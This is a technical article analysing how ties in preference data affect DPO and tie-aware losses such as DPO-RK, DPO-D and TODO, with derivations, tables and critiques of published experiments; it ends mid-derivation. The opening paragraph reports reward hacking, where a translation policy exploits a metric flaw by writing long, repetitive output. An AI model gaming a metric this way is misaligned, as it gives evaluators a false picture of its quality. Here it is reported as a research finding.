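Adding ties did help when β was too low. At β = 0.1, the Chinese-to-English policy trained only on clear pairs had a KL divergence of 174 and produced translations three times as long as the human ones. Their BLEURT score was 67.7, the highest for DPO in the experiment, but their COMET score was well below that of the starting model. Chen and colleagues describe such long, repetitive translations as reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a flaw in the metric. With ties added at the same β, the translations were 1.16 times as long as the human ones, and the COMET score rose above the starting model's.

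The French-to-English results at β = 0.1 followed the same pattern. Training without ties produced translations 1.4 times as long as the human ones, while training with ties produced translations of about the same length as the human ones. So plain DPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen β when the training data includes ties. A developer who tunes β can get the same protection by choosing a higher value, which also gave slightly better translations on Chinese to English.

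### How ties shrink the reward margin

Chen and colleagues tracked training of the Chinese-to-English policy at β = 0.7. With clear pairs alone, the margins grew, the loss fell, and the weights became small after about 500 batches. With ties added, the margins on clear pairs grew much less, and those on ties stayed near zero on average. The weights remained high because the ties had small margins and so kept producing large updates.

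The loss on the ties rose during training even though their average margin barely moved. Suppose two tied pairs both start at d = 0, where each has a loss of 0.69. If learning from clear pairs shifts one to d = 3 and the other to d = −3, their average margin is still zero, but their losses are 0.05 and 3.05, an average of 1.55. Learning from clear pairs therefore tends to move the margins on ties away from zero, and about half of them move against their arbitrary labels. Training on those labels pulls the margins back towards zero.

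The same shrinkage appears on pairs the policy had not seen. Chen and colleagues built 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from another translation test set and measured the margins, shown here as the mean and standard deviation at β = 0.1.

| Training data | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |

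The average margin on clear pairs fell from 8.2 to 2.4. It fell similarly at β = 0.5, from 9.5 to 2.3, and at β = 1, from 10.0 to 2.5.

When trained without ties, the policy was also very confident about tied pairs. Its average margin on them was close to zero only because large positive and negative margins cancelled out. A margin of 13 means that the policy predicts a preference of more than 99.999% for one of two almost equal translations. Adding ties to the training data moved the predictions towards 50%.

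Any positive margin ranks the better answer first, so a smaller margin does not necessarily mean a worse ranking. Chen and colleagues also sorted the new pairs with a rule that, at their setting, calls a pair tied when its margin is between about −0.85 and 0.85. Adding ties to DPO's training raised the share of tied pairs that this rule identified from 33.1% to 62.1%, but lowered the share of clear pairs assigned the right winner from 87.1% to 72.0%.

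The second model probably put some of the clear pairs it missed in the right order, but with margins inside the tie band. Under another rule with a wider band, reaching about 1.39, the share of clear pairs with the right winner fell further, to 59.1%. About 13% of the clear pairs therefore had margins between 0.85 and 1.39, and many others may have margins just above zero. Ties in training clearly made DPO less confident, but these figures don't show how much the ties hurt its ranking.

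### Replacing pairs and adding them answer different questions

If a developer had 16,000 clear pairs and 4,000 ties, the comparison Guo and colleagues make would in effect be between training on all of these and training on 20,000 clear pairs. This helps in deciding what data to collect, such as whether to pay for pairs whose answers are easier to tell apart. It is less useful for deciding whether to discard ties already in the dataset, because discarding them would leave only 16,000 pairs.

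Chen and colleagues compare training on the 16,000 clear pairs with training on the full set, which is the choice most developers face. Both sets contain the same clear pairs, so a shortage of them can't explain the lower scores with ties. The translation sets with ties were also twice as large, so each pass involved more updates. More updates would normally move the policy further from the reference policy, but it usually ended up closer, which strengthens the evidence that ties regularise training. It is unclear whether the extra updates contributed to the loss in performance.

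Only Chatarena contains ties that annotators declared. Training on them as wins lowered DPO's accuracy by 1.1 points but raised its MT-Bench score by 0.21. The case against training on ties as wins is therefore weakest for declared ties.

An experiment that needs fairly little compute would connect the two designs. It would train DPO several times on each of three datasets: 16,000 clear UltraFeedback pairs, the same pairs plus 4,000 ties, and 20,000 clear pairs. Comparing the results would separate the harm done by ties from the harm of having fewer clear pairs. Guo and colleagues ran versions of the last two, but not the first. Chen and colleagues ran versions of the first two, but used a single random seed throughout.

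## How can a training loss represent a tie?

A loss can represent a tie if the preference model it is derived from assigns ties a probability. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties in 1967 and 1970, and Chen et al. and Guo et al. later used DPO's implicit reward in the extended models. The resulting losses increase the reward margin on clear pairs and pull it towards zero on tied pairs.

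*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reports that both original papers illustrated their models with an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. The secretary had no preference in 43 of the 300 comparisons (14%), close to UltraFeedback's tie rate of 17%.

### Rao and Kupper: differences too small to notice

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) imagined a judge who cannot perceive small differences. The judge perceives the gap between two rewards as d plus random noise, and names a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold α in one direction or the other. With the same noise that produces the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities are

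P(first wins) = σ(d − α)

P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)

and a tie takes up the rest. To simplify that remainder, let u = exp(α − d) and v = exp(α + d). The win probabilities are then 1/(1 + u) and 1/(1 + v), and subtracting both from 1 leaves (uv − 1) / ((1 + u)(1 + v)). Since uv = exp(2α),

P(tie) = (exp(2α) − 1) × σ(d − α) × σ(−d − α)

At α = 0 ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

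### Davidson: fixed odds between the two wins

The threshold also changes the ratio between the two answers' win probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer is exp(d) times as likely to win as the second, or 2.7 times at d = 1. With α = ln 3 (about 1.10), the Rao–Kupper model raises that ratio to 4.4. Roger Davidson (1970) wanted a model that kept the ratio at exp(d) however common ties were, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product).

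These two requirements fix the model. The three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

first wins : second wins : tie = exp(d/2) : exp(−d/2) : 2ν

where ν sets how common ties are. Dividing each term by the sum of all three gives the probabilities. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list the model's properties, including the probability that two equal items tie, which is ν / (1 + ν) in this notation.

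With α = ln 3 and ν = 1, equal answers tie half the time in both models, but the models differ as the gap grows:

| Reward gap d | Rao–Kupper: first wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: first wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

The models also differ in what they imply when a developer discards ties. Under Davidson's model, the remaining comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so DPO's assumption still holds for them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that Davidson's model separates whether there is a winner from which item wins, and that the Rao–Kupper model does not.

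If the Rao–Kupper model with α = ln 3 is right, discarding ties makes preferences look stronger than they are. At a gap of d = 1, the better answer wins 81% of the comparisons that have a winner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 would give only 73%, so fitting that model to these comparisons would give a gap of 1.47. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses how fitting the wrong model biases measured preference strength, and proposes a correction.

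Guo and colleagues call Davidson's model an ad hoc correction. The Rao–Kupper model does explain more clearly how a judge reaches a tie, but that doesn't show that it describes judgements of text better.

### DPO-RK, DPO-D and TODO

Both models depend on the rewards only through their difference, so the term β log Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. Chen and colleagues replaced d with DPO's reward margin and took the negative logarithm of each probability. This gives DPO-RK (for Rao–Kupper) and DPO-D (for Davidson). With S = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν, the losses are:

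| | Clear pair | Tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-RK | −log σ(d − α) | −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(exp(2α) − 1) |
| DPO-D | log S − d/2 | log S − log(2ν) |

Each training pair needs a flag that marks it as clear or tied. For a tied pair, swapping the answers changes d to −d and leaves the loss the same, so nobody has to pick an arbitrary winner.

Guo and colleagues' method, TODO, uses the same loss as DPO-RK. They derive it from the Rao–Kupper threshold, write exp(α) as φ, and call the result the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley–Terry model. The two methods differ only in their default threshold, which is α = 0.5 for TODO and α = ln 3 for DPO-RK.

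In DPO-RK, the loss on a tied pair is the sum of the two clear-pair losses, one with each answer as the winner, minus a constant. In DPO-D it is their average minus a constant, because of the geometric mean in Davidson's model. The constants don't affect training if α and ν are fixed. A developer could therefore train DPO-RK with only the clear-pair loss by including every tied pair once in each direction. For DPO-D, each copy would have half the usual weight. This half weight matches Firth and colleagues' point that a tie in Davidson's model counts as half a win for each side.

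At ν = 1, DPO-D gives the first answer a probability of σ(d/2)² of winning, and a tie has probability 2 × σ(d/2) × σ(−d/2). These are the probabilities that would result if the judge made two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, each with half the margin, and declared a tie when they disagreed. DPO-D at β = 0.2 is therefore equivalent to DPO at β = 0.1 with each clear pair counted twice and each tied pair included once in each direction (a later section covers balanced labels in DPO itself).

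### Clear pairs raise the margin and ties pull it back

For all these losses, the gradient has the same form as DPO's:

−β × w × [∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)]

A positive weight w raises the first answer's log-probability and lowers the second's. A negative weight does the reverse. In DPO-RK, the weight is σ(α − d) for a clear pair and σ(α − d) − σ(α + d) for a tie. In DPO-D with ν = 1, it is σ(−d/2) for a clear pair and σ(−d/2) − 0.5 for a tie. With the default settings, the weights are:

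| Margin d | DPO, clear | DPO-RK, clear | DPO-D, clear | DPO-RK, tie | DPO-D, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

The weight on a tie has the opposite sign to the margin d, so the update always moves the margin towards zero. At small margins, DPO-RK's weight is about three times the size of DPO-D's. At very large positive margins, DPO-RK's weight approaches −1 and DPO-D's approaches −0.5.

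Tied pairs have no effect on the first update, when every margin is still zero. They affect training only after updates from clear pairs have moved the tied pairs' margins away from zero, whereas DPO trains the model to prefer the labelled winner of a tied pair from the start.

In TODO, an update from a tied pair raises one answer's log-probability and lowers the other's, so it cannot reinforce both. The gradient therefore doesn't directly support Guo and colleagues' suggestion that TODO can learn the content and format of both tied answers at once, and so get more varied information from the same data. The policy can instead learn from a tie that the differences between the two answers should not affect the reward.

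These losses also treat clear pairs differently from DPO, as the table shows. DPO-RK starts with a weight of 0.75 on them instead of 0.5, and both losses keep pushing the margin up for longer than DPO does. If DPO-RK does better than DPO, the cause may be this stronger push, its treatment of ties, or both.

### What the threshold means

In the Rao–Kupper model, two answers with equal rewards tie with probability 1 − 2σ(−α), which equals tanh(α/2). Chen and colleagues assumed that such answers tie half the time, which gives α = ln 3, and did not tune α further. With TODO's default of α = 0.5, such answers tie 24% of the time.

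A tie can be the most likely of the three outcomes only if its probability exceeds one third when d = 0, which requires α to be above ln 2 (about 0.69). TODO's default α is below this threshold, so a tie is never the most likely outcome, even for two answers with identical rewards. At α = ln 3, a tie is the most likely outcome whenever d is between −0.85 and 0.85.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with five thresholds on their UltraFeedback and Chatarena sets. The last four columns show preference accuracy as a percentage.

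| α | Equal answers tie | A win is likeliest when d exceeds | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatarena, no ties | Chatarena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0 | 77.20 | 76.40 | 76.80 | 78.47 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0 | 77.67 | 76.40 | 77.00 | 77.93 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0 | 77.33 | 76.87 | 77.53 | 77.87 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.28 | Diverged | 75.47 | 77.27 | 76.40 |
| 1.2 | 54% | 1.00 | Diverged | 75.33 | Diverged | Diverged |

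For thresholds α between 0.1 and 0.5, accuracy on each dataset varies by less than 0.8 points, which is within the sampling noise. The paper's text gives α = 0.5 as TODO's setting, but the TODO scores in its comparison with DPO, KTO, SimPO and ODPO are identical to those of the α = 0.1 runs.

α = 0.1 works surprisingly well, given that it allows no pair more than a 5% chance of a tie and up to 20% of the training pairs were ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, an average tie rate of 20% requires an α of at least 0.41. TODO's results at low thresholds therefore don't depend on accurately modelling how often judges declare ties. The pull towards zero may be enough to produce those results, and it is slightly stronger at low thresholds. At d = 1, the weight on a tie is −0.46 for α = 0.1 and −0.37 for α = ln 3.

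One of Guo and colleagues' arguments against very small thresholds fails for the same reason. They say the weight of tied data is proportional to exp(2α), but the factor exp(2α) − 1 is inside a logarithm, so it adds a constant to the loss and does not affect the gradient. They also require the initial loss to be at most 1.5 on ties and 1.0 on clear pairs. When every margin is zero, only thresholds between about 0.45 and 0.54 meet both limits, yet runs outside that range did equally well.

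### Why did large thresholds fail for TODO but not for DPO-RK?

TODO diverged at α = 0.8 on one dataset and at α = 1.2 on three, but Chen and colleagues used 1.10 throughout. Part of TODO's apparent decline comes from the scoring rule, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if a win for the better answer was the most likely outcome. At α = 1.2, a pair whose better answer leads by 0.9 counts as an error, although the model ranks the two answers correctly. The scoring rule can't explain the divergence, or the fall in MT-Bench scores on UltraFeedback with ties from 5.91 at α = 0.5 to 5.41 at α = 1.2.

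Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to vanishing gradients, because the slope of the logistic function is small when α is large. But training uses the gradient of the logistic function's logarithm, which gives a clear pair a weight of σ(α − d). When training starts, at d = 0, that weight rises from 0.62 to 0.77 as α goes from 0.5 to 1.2, so a larger threshold makes the first updates on clear pairs bigger.

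The choice of β is a more plausible reason. The weight on a clear pair falls below one half only when d exceeds α, and d is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. Guo and colleagues used β = 0.01, so at α = 0.8 the log-ratios must differ by more than 80. Chen and colleagues used values of β from 0.04 to 1.2 for DPO-RK, so the required difference ranges from 27 down to 0.9. Their method also had trouble at a low β in French-to-English translation, where the policy trained with β = 0.1 wrote translations 1.6 times as long as the human ones. The summarisation runs had no obvious problem at even lower values.

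The data may also matter, because all of Chen and colleagues' DPO-RK runs included ties, which limit how far the policy moves. On UltraFeedback, TODO diverged at the two largest thresholds without ties but at neither with 20% ties. On Chatarena, however, it diverged at α = 1.2 with or without ties, so ties don't always prevent divergence. Running TODO with α = ln 3 and β = 0.1 on the same UltraFeedback sets would help separate these explanations.

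### One threshold for every prompt?

Using a single α or ν assumes that equally good answers tie at the same rate on every prompt. This is doubtful, because Tang and colleagues found that draws are more common on easy and objective questions. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) relaxes the same assumption for leaderboards by giving each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter, which combines a contribution from each chatbot.

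A prompt in a preference dataset often appears in only one comparison, whereas a chatbot takes part in many. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) faced this problem in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* when they estimated how noisy the judgements on each prompt were. In their HelpSteer2 training data, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had only one distinct pair of answers. They trained a small network to predict the noise level from features of the prompt, and a developer could try the same for the tie threshold.

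The tie parameter ν can also be estimated after training. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025), which studies contests such as chess, argues that Davidson's model works best if the strengths are estimated first and held fixed while the tie parameter is fitted. For a language model, this would mean training on clear pairs and then choosing ν to match the observed ties. The resulting model could predict ties, but the ties would not influence the policy.

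### Can ODPO's offset serve as the threshold?

If every pair has the same offset Δ, ODPO's loss is −log σ(d − Δ), which equals the Rao–Kupper loss for a clear pair with α = Δ. TODO trained without ties is therefore ODPO with a fixed offset, so any advantage over DPO in that setting comes from the offset.

At d = 0 and Δ = ln 3, each answer has a 25% chance of beating the other by more than the offset. Rao and Kupper assign the remaining 50% to a tie, while Amini and colleagues don't assign it to any outcome. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their own margin losses also leave some probability unassigned, and note that a full model of the labels would also have to represent ties or explain how they were removed.

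Guo and colleagues propose to extend ODPO by replacing α in the loss for ties with ODPO's score-based offset, Δ. As written, this fails for the pairs it is meant to handle, because the formula contains log(exp(2Δ) − 1). If the offset is the raw score gap, equal scores give Δ = 0 and the loss is infinite. If the offset is logarithmic, it is undefined for equal scores, and for gaps below 1 the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number.

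Dropping the constant would avoid the error without changing the gradient, but the offset would still be a poor threshold. The offset is largest for pairs whose scores differ most, so those pairs would have the widest band for ties. A threshold should be the smallest difference the judge can perceive, which can't depend on the judge's verdict.

A sounder way to combine ties with strengths of preference is to use several fixed thresholds. Agresti shows that the Rao–Kupper model is the three-outcome case of a general model for ordered judgements, and fits a seven-outcome version to the typewriter ribbon data. Under the estimated thresholds, a perceived gap below 0.37 in either direction meant no preference, 0.37 to 0.83 a mild one, 0.83 to 2.40 a moderate one, and anything larger a strong one.

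As a training loss, this would differ from ODPO, which always rewards a larger margin. A "moderate" label would pull the margin towards the middle of its band, at about 1.6, so it would lower a margin of 5. Only "strong" labels would push the margin up without limit.

### Adding ties to SimPO or KTO

SimPO needs little change to represent ties because its loss, −log σ(d − γ), already has the Rao–Kupper form, with the target margin γ as the threshold. A developer could add the matching loss for ties or include each tied pair in both directions. The usual values of γ, from 0.3 to 1.6, would imply that equal answers tie between 15% and 66% of the time. Meng and colleagues chose those values to improve the policy's answers, so there is no reason to expect the implied tie rates to match real ones.

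Ties keep the policy close to its starting point in DPO-RK, but they might not in SimPO, because SimPO's margin doesn't involve the reference policy.

KTO is harder to extend to ties because it has no probability for the outcome of a comparison. Including a tied pair in both directions doesn't work, because each answer is then labelled once as desirable and once as undesirable, and with equal weights the two updates cancel. A third label for single answers, such as "neutral", would mean something different from a tie, because two excellent answers can tie without either being neutral.

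The most direct solution is to keep KTO's loss for single answers and add the Rao–Kupper loss for tied pairs. The reference point z₀ would cancel because d is the difference between the two log-ratios. This would preserve the meaning of a "both bad" vote, because KTO's loss would make both answers less likely while the added loss kept their rewards close together. But it would require paired answers, which KTO was designed to do without, and a new parameter to balance the two losses. KTO's factor for a single answer never exceeds 0.25, while the weight on a tie can approach 1, so ties could dominate training without this parameter.

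## Do losses that model ties perform better?

Tie-aware losses have usually done slightly better than DPO on training data that include ties. But TODO also beats DPO on data without ties, so at least part of its lead comes from how it treats clear pairs. The best evidence that ties themselves help comes from translation, where DPO-D stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO did and translated at least as well.

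### TODO against the binary losses

Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B with TODO, using the same four sets of 20,000 pairs as for the binary losses. The table compares TODO with the best binary loss on each set.

| | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatarena, no ties | Chatarena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%), TODO | 77.20 | 76.40 | 76.80 | 78.47 |
| Accuracy (%), best binary loss | 77.80 (SimPO) | 76.35 (SimPO) | 77.47 (DPO) | 76.33 (DPO, SimPO) |
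| MT-Bench, TODO | 5.85 | 5.96 | 5.52 | 5.83 |
| MT-Bench, best binary loss | 5.95 (ODPO) | 5.69 (SimPO) | 5.50 (DPO) | 5.71 (DPO) |

With ties in the data, TODO leads on all four measures. Its accuracy lead on UltraFeedback is at most one pair in 1,500. Its lead on Chatarena is 32 pairs, which would be significant at the 5% level if the two models gave different results on fewer than about 265 pairs. That is plausible for models trained from the same starting point on the same data.

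These TODO scores come from the runs at α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, the stated default, TODO still has the highest accuracy with ties, by 0.5 points on UltraFeedback and 1.5 on Chatarena. At α = 0.8, the Chatarena lead disappears.

TODO's MT-Bench leads are weak evidence that it performs better. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 on tie-free UltraFeedback lowered its score from 5.85 to 5.44, while its accuracy rose slightly. This small change in α moved the score by 0.41, more than TODO's largest lead in the table (0.27).

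### How much of TODO's lead comes from ties?

Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with TODO at the four tie ratios they used for DPO. Each cell gives TODO's score, with its lead over DPO in brackets.

| TODO result | No ties | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 6.74 (+0.28) | 6.62 (+0.27) | 6.41 (+0.21) | 6.24 (+0.10) |
| Llama 3, MT-Bench | 6.74 (+0.05) | 6.67 (+0.15) | 6.91 (+0.18) | 6.69 (−0.02) |
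| Mistral, RewardBench | 73.64 (+2.61) | 73.66 (+1.79) | 72.58 (+0.92) | 72.53 (+3.30) |
| Llama 3, RewardBench | 76.01 (+1.05) | 76.81 (+2.36) | 75.97 (+1.02) | 75.45 (+0.86) |
| Mistral, six-test average | 71.02 (+4.78) | 71.06 (+0.48) | 71.17 (+0.39) | 67.37 (+1.80) |
| Llama 3, six-test average | 71.03 (+0.28) | 70.86 (+0.18) | 70.98 (+0.56) | 71.13 (+0.61) |

TODO leads in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama 3's MT-Bench score at 30% ties, where TODO trails by only about three points over 160 marks, although Guo and colleagues write that it wins on every training set. The 24 comparisons come from just eight pairs of training runs, but a loss with no advantage would be unlikely to lead so often.

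In four of the six rows, TODO's lead over DPO is larger without ties than with 30% ties. If TODO's treatment of ties produced the lead, the lead should be close to zero without ties and grow with the tie ratio. Any real advantage without ties must come from TODO's fixed offset, and a better-tuned β might give DPO the same improvement.

Ties don't clearly improve TODO either. Guo and colleagues conclude that mixing in the right proportion of ties improves alignment, because TODO scores best at a tie ratio above zero in five of the six rows. But three of the four ratios are above zero, so if ties had no effect, the best score would still fall on one of those three in four or five of the six rows. The best ratio also varies, from 10% on RewardBench to 20% or 30% on the six-test average.

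The evidence from MT-Bench conflicts. In the table, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the score of Mistral trained with TODO fell with each increase in the share of ties, from 6.74 with none to 6.24 with 30%. In the runs with different thresholds, where GPT-4o was the judge, ties raised TODO's score in all seven settings where training succeeded both with and without them, by 0.18 on average. Both sets of results include Mistral at α = 0.5 on UltraFeedback, with no ties and with 20%. In that setting, ties raised the score by 0.18 according to GPT-4o and lowered it by 0.33 according to GPT-4 Turbo. Unless Guo and colleagues retrained the models in between, the two judges ranked the same two models in opposite order.

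TODO's lead on RewardBench comes almost entirely from one of the five groups of pairs in the average, which is drawn from older preference datasets. In that group, TODO beats DPO by 11 to 12 points with Mistral and by 5 to 7 points with Llama 3. Averaged over the other four groups, TODO is ahead in four of the eight comparisons and behind in four, and the mean difference is almost zero. With Mistral, TODO's lead on the older pairs is about the same without ties (11.8 points) as with 30% ties (11.5 points).

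With Llama 3, ties may have had a small effect. TODO's accuracy on the older pairs stayed at about 60% at every tie ratio, while DPO's fell from 54.8% to 52.9%. These results are consistent with ties slightly harming DPO but not TODO, though the drop is small and comes from single runs.

### DPO-RK and DPO-D: similar quality, less drift

Chen and colleagues trained DPO-RK and DPO-D on the same mix of clear and tied pairs that had lowered DPO's scores in translation and summarisation. The table gives each method's best score, with the KL divergence in brackets. Where several runs share the best score, the table shows the run with the lowest divergence.

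| Task | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO-RK, with ties | DPO-D, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English (BLEURT) | 67.1 (29) | 67.1 (12) | 67.1 (13) |
| French to English (BLEURT) | 76.5 (11) | 76.6 (13) | 76.6 (10) |
| Summaries (win rate, %) | 71.5 (57) | 68.0 (12) | 71.5 (54) |

Adding ties therefore no longer reduces translation quality. Chen and colleagues also argue that both methods match DPO at a lower KL divergence, though how well this holds depends on the task.

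For Chinese to English, the divergence is less than half as large. But the largest β tested for DPO on clear pairs was 1.55, where the divergence was 29 and the score had not begun to fall. Most of the DPO-RK and DPO-D runs had a lower divergence. A larger β might have brought DPO's divergence into the same range at the same quality, so the two curves don't show which method is better there.

The advantage disappears in French-to-English translation, where the curves do overlap. At a divergence of about 11, DPO on clear pairs produced translations of normal length that scored 86.5 on COMET, while DPO-RK's were 20% too long and scored 85.8. DPO-RK also got worse as β increased from 0.7 to 1.2, and one DPO-D run produced translations more than four times as long as the human ones. The training data had only about 800 clear and 800 tied pairs, which may explain the instability.

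Summarisation gives the fairest comparison, because all three methods have runs at similar divergences:

| KL divergence | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO-RK, with ties | DPO-D, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| 10 to 12 | 63.7 | 68.0 | 67.2 |
| 22 to 27 | 62.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 |

The tie-aware losses have win rates 3.5 to 6.6 points higher. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so no single comparison is convincing, but all six favor the tie-aware losses. This gives developers a reason to prefer these losses, but only if they want to stay close to the reference policy. DPO on clear pairs reached a win rate of 71.5% at a high divergence, and neither of the others beat it.

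### Separating ties from the change of loss

These comparisons change two things at once, because DPO-RK and DPO-D add tied pairs and also treat clear pairs differently from DPO. For DPO-D, the existing runs can help separate the two effects, because DPO-D without tied pairs is equivalent to DPO at half the β with each clear pair counted twice. The double counting hardly matters, because the optimiser rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. A DPO run on clear pairs at β = 0.4 therefore shows roughly what DPO-D at β = 0.8 would do without tied pairs.

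| Task | β (DPO / DPO-D) | KL, no ties | KL, with ties | Score, no ties | Score, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.2 / 0.4 | 68.1 | 17.0 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| Chinese to English | 0.3 / 0.6 | 62.9 | 26.9 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| Chinese to English | 0.4 / 0.8 | 56.0 | 13.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |
| Chinese to English | 0.5 / 1.0 | 51.0 | 10.1 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| French to English | 0.5 / 1.0 | 16.7 | 10.3 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
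| Summaries | 0.025 / 0.05 | 97.0 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.8 |
| Summaries | 0.05 / 0.1 | 60.3 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Summaries | 0.1 / 0.2 | 26.8 | 39.2 | 62.5 | 66.0 |

In all five translation comparisons, ties lowered the divergence and raised the score. For Chinese-to-English translation, they cut the divergence to between one fifth and about two fifths of its previous value. The results for summaries were mixed, and the differences in win rate were within the noise. Ties made up half of the translation pairs but only about 15% of the summary pairs, so a weaker effect on summaries is unsurprising.

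A higher β could explain part of the improvement in translation, since DPO on clear pairs also improved as β rose, reaching a score of 67.1. Adding ties let DPO-D reach that score at a divergence of 13, and at values of β where DPO had a large divergence and scored lower.

Chen and colleagues did not run DPO-RK on clear pairs alone as a control, so its results may be due as much to its offset as to the ties.

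### Telling wins from ties

A policy trained with any of these losses can also classify a pair of answers as a win for one or a tie. The policy gives a reward margin for the pair, and the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula converts that margin into the most likely outcome. Chen and colleagues tested this on the held-out Chinese-to-English pairs they had used to measure reward margins. Half of these pairs are ties, so calling every pair a tie would score 50%.

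| Rule and training (β = 0.1) | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper: DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Rao–Kupper: DPO, with ties as wins | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper: DPO-RK, with ties | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson: DPO, clear pairs only | 65.3% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| Davidson: DPO, with ties as wins | 71.0% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
| Davidson: DPO-D, with ties | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

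Sampling error on almost 8,000 pairs is about half a point, so these differences are not due to the choice of test pairs. More than half of the gain comes from adding ties to the training data, even when the loss is still DPO and each tie is given an arbitrary winner. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, adding ties gains 6.9 points and the tie-aware loss gains another 6.1. Under Davidson's rule, the gains are 5.7 and 2.8 points.

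The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because its margins tend to be larger and Chen and colleagues did not fit a separate tie band to them. But a wider band would not have helped much. After DPO training on clear pairs, the margins on ties varied so much that any band wide enough to include most ties would also include most clear pairs. With DPO-RK, the standard deviation of the margins on ties was only 1.3, a tenth of DPO's, and the average margin on clear pairs was 2.9.

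Accuracy fell at higher values of β. DPO-RK scored 64.2% at β = 0.5 and 58.5% at β = 1. The fall came mostly from tied pairs, where accuracy dropped from 71.7% to 43.5%. Accuracy on clear pairs barely changed, from 74.5% to 73.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong regularisation impedes preference ranking, but that should have lowered accuracy on clear pairs too. A more likely reason is that the tie band is fixed in units of d. A pair counts as tied if its log-ratios differ by less than 8.5 at β = 0.1, but by less than 0.85 at β = 1, and the policy's log-ratios did not shrink enough to compensate.

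These ties are pairs of translations with nearly equal BLEURT scores, so the test measures how well a policy has learned which translations BLEURT rates as equal, and people might rate them differently. Better classification also doesn't guarantee better writing. DPO-RK and DPO-D did much better than DPO on this test, but their translations only matched DPO's best.

### Other kinds of tie in translation and mathematics

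In the 2025 version of their work, Chen and colleagues report that their losses also outperform DPO in experiments on translation and mathematical reasoning. The ties in these experiments arise in different ways, which affects how the gains should be interpreted.

For translation, Chen and colleagues used the ALMA-R preference dataset and counted a pair as tied when automatic metrics disagreed about which translation was better. They tried five values of β and compared the best runs. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained with ties, scored higher on all the metrics than DPO trained on clear pairs. A tie in this dataset can mean that one translation is more fluent and the other more accurate. A loss that pulls the two translations' rewards together discourages the policy from improving on one metric at the expense of another, which would help explain why all of them improved.

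For mathematics, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 70.9% of GSM8K's problems before preference tuning. They sampled eight solutions to each training problem and, if all eight were correct, took two at random as a tied pair. DPO-RK and DPO-D again did better than DPO, which they attribute to "higher preservation of correctness", meaning that the policy kept solving problems it could already solve.

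That explanation fits how the losses work. When all eight solutions to a problem are correct, training only on right-and-wrong pairs would skip the problem. Using tied pairs includes it, and the update keeps the relative odds of the two correct solutions near those of the reference policy. But the tie-aware runs therefore included easy problems that the DPO runs did not. Training DPO on the same problems, with an arbitrary winner in each tied pair, would show whether the loss matters or only the wider range of problems. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so a single accuracy figure near 71% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and confirming a small gain would require repeated runs.

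### Reward models and the bias from forced choices

How ties are handled also matters for the reward models used in RLHF. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* analyses what happens when judges who would have called a tie must pick a winner. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. Ten reward models that another group had trained on the preference data scored the two answers an average of 0.0027 apart.

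The analysis assumes that judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random when they see no difference. The first answer then wins with probability

P(first wins) + ½ × P(tie)

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those labels learns a gap with the correct sign but too small a size. With θ = exp(α), the learned gap is

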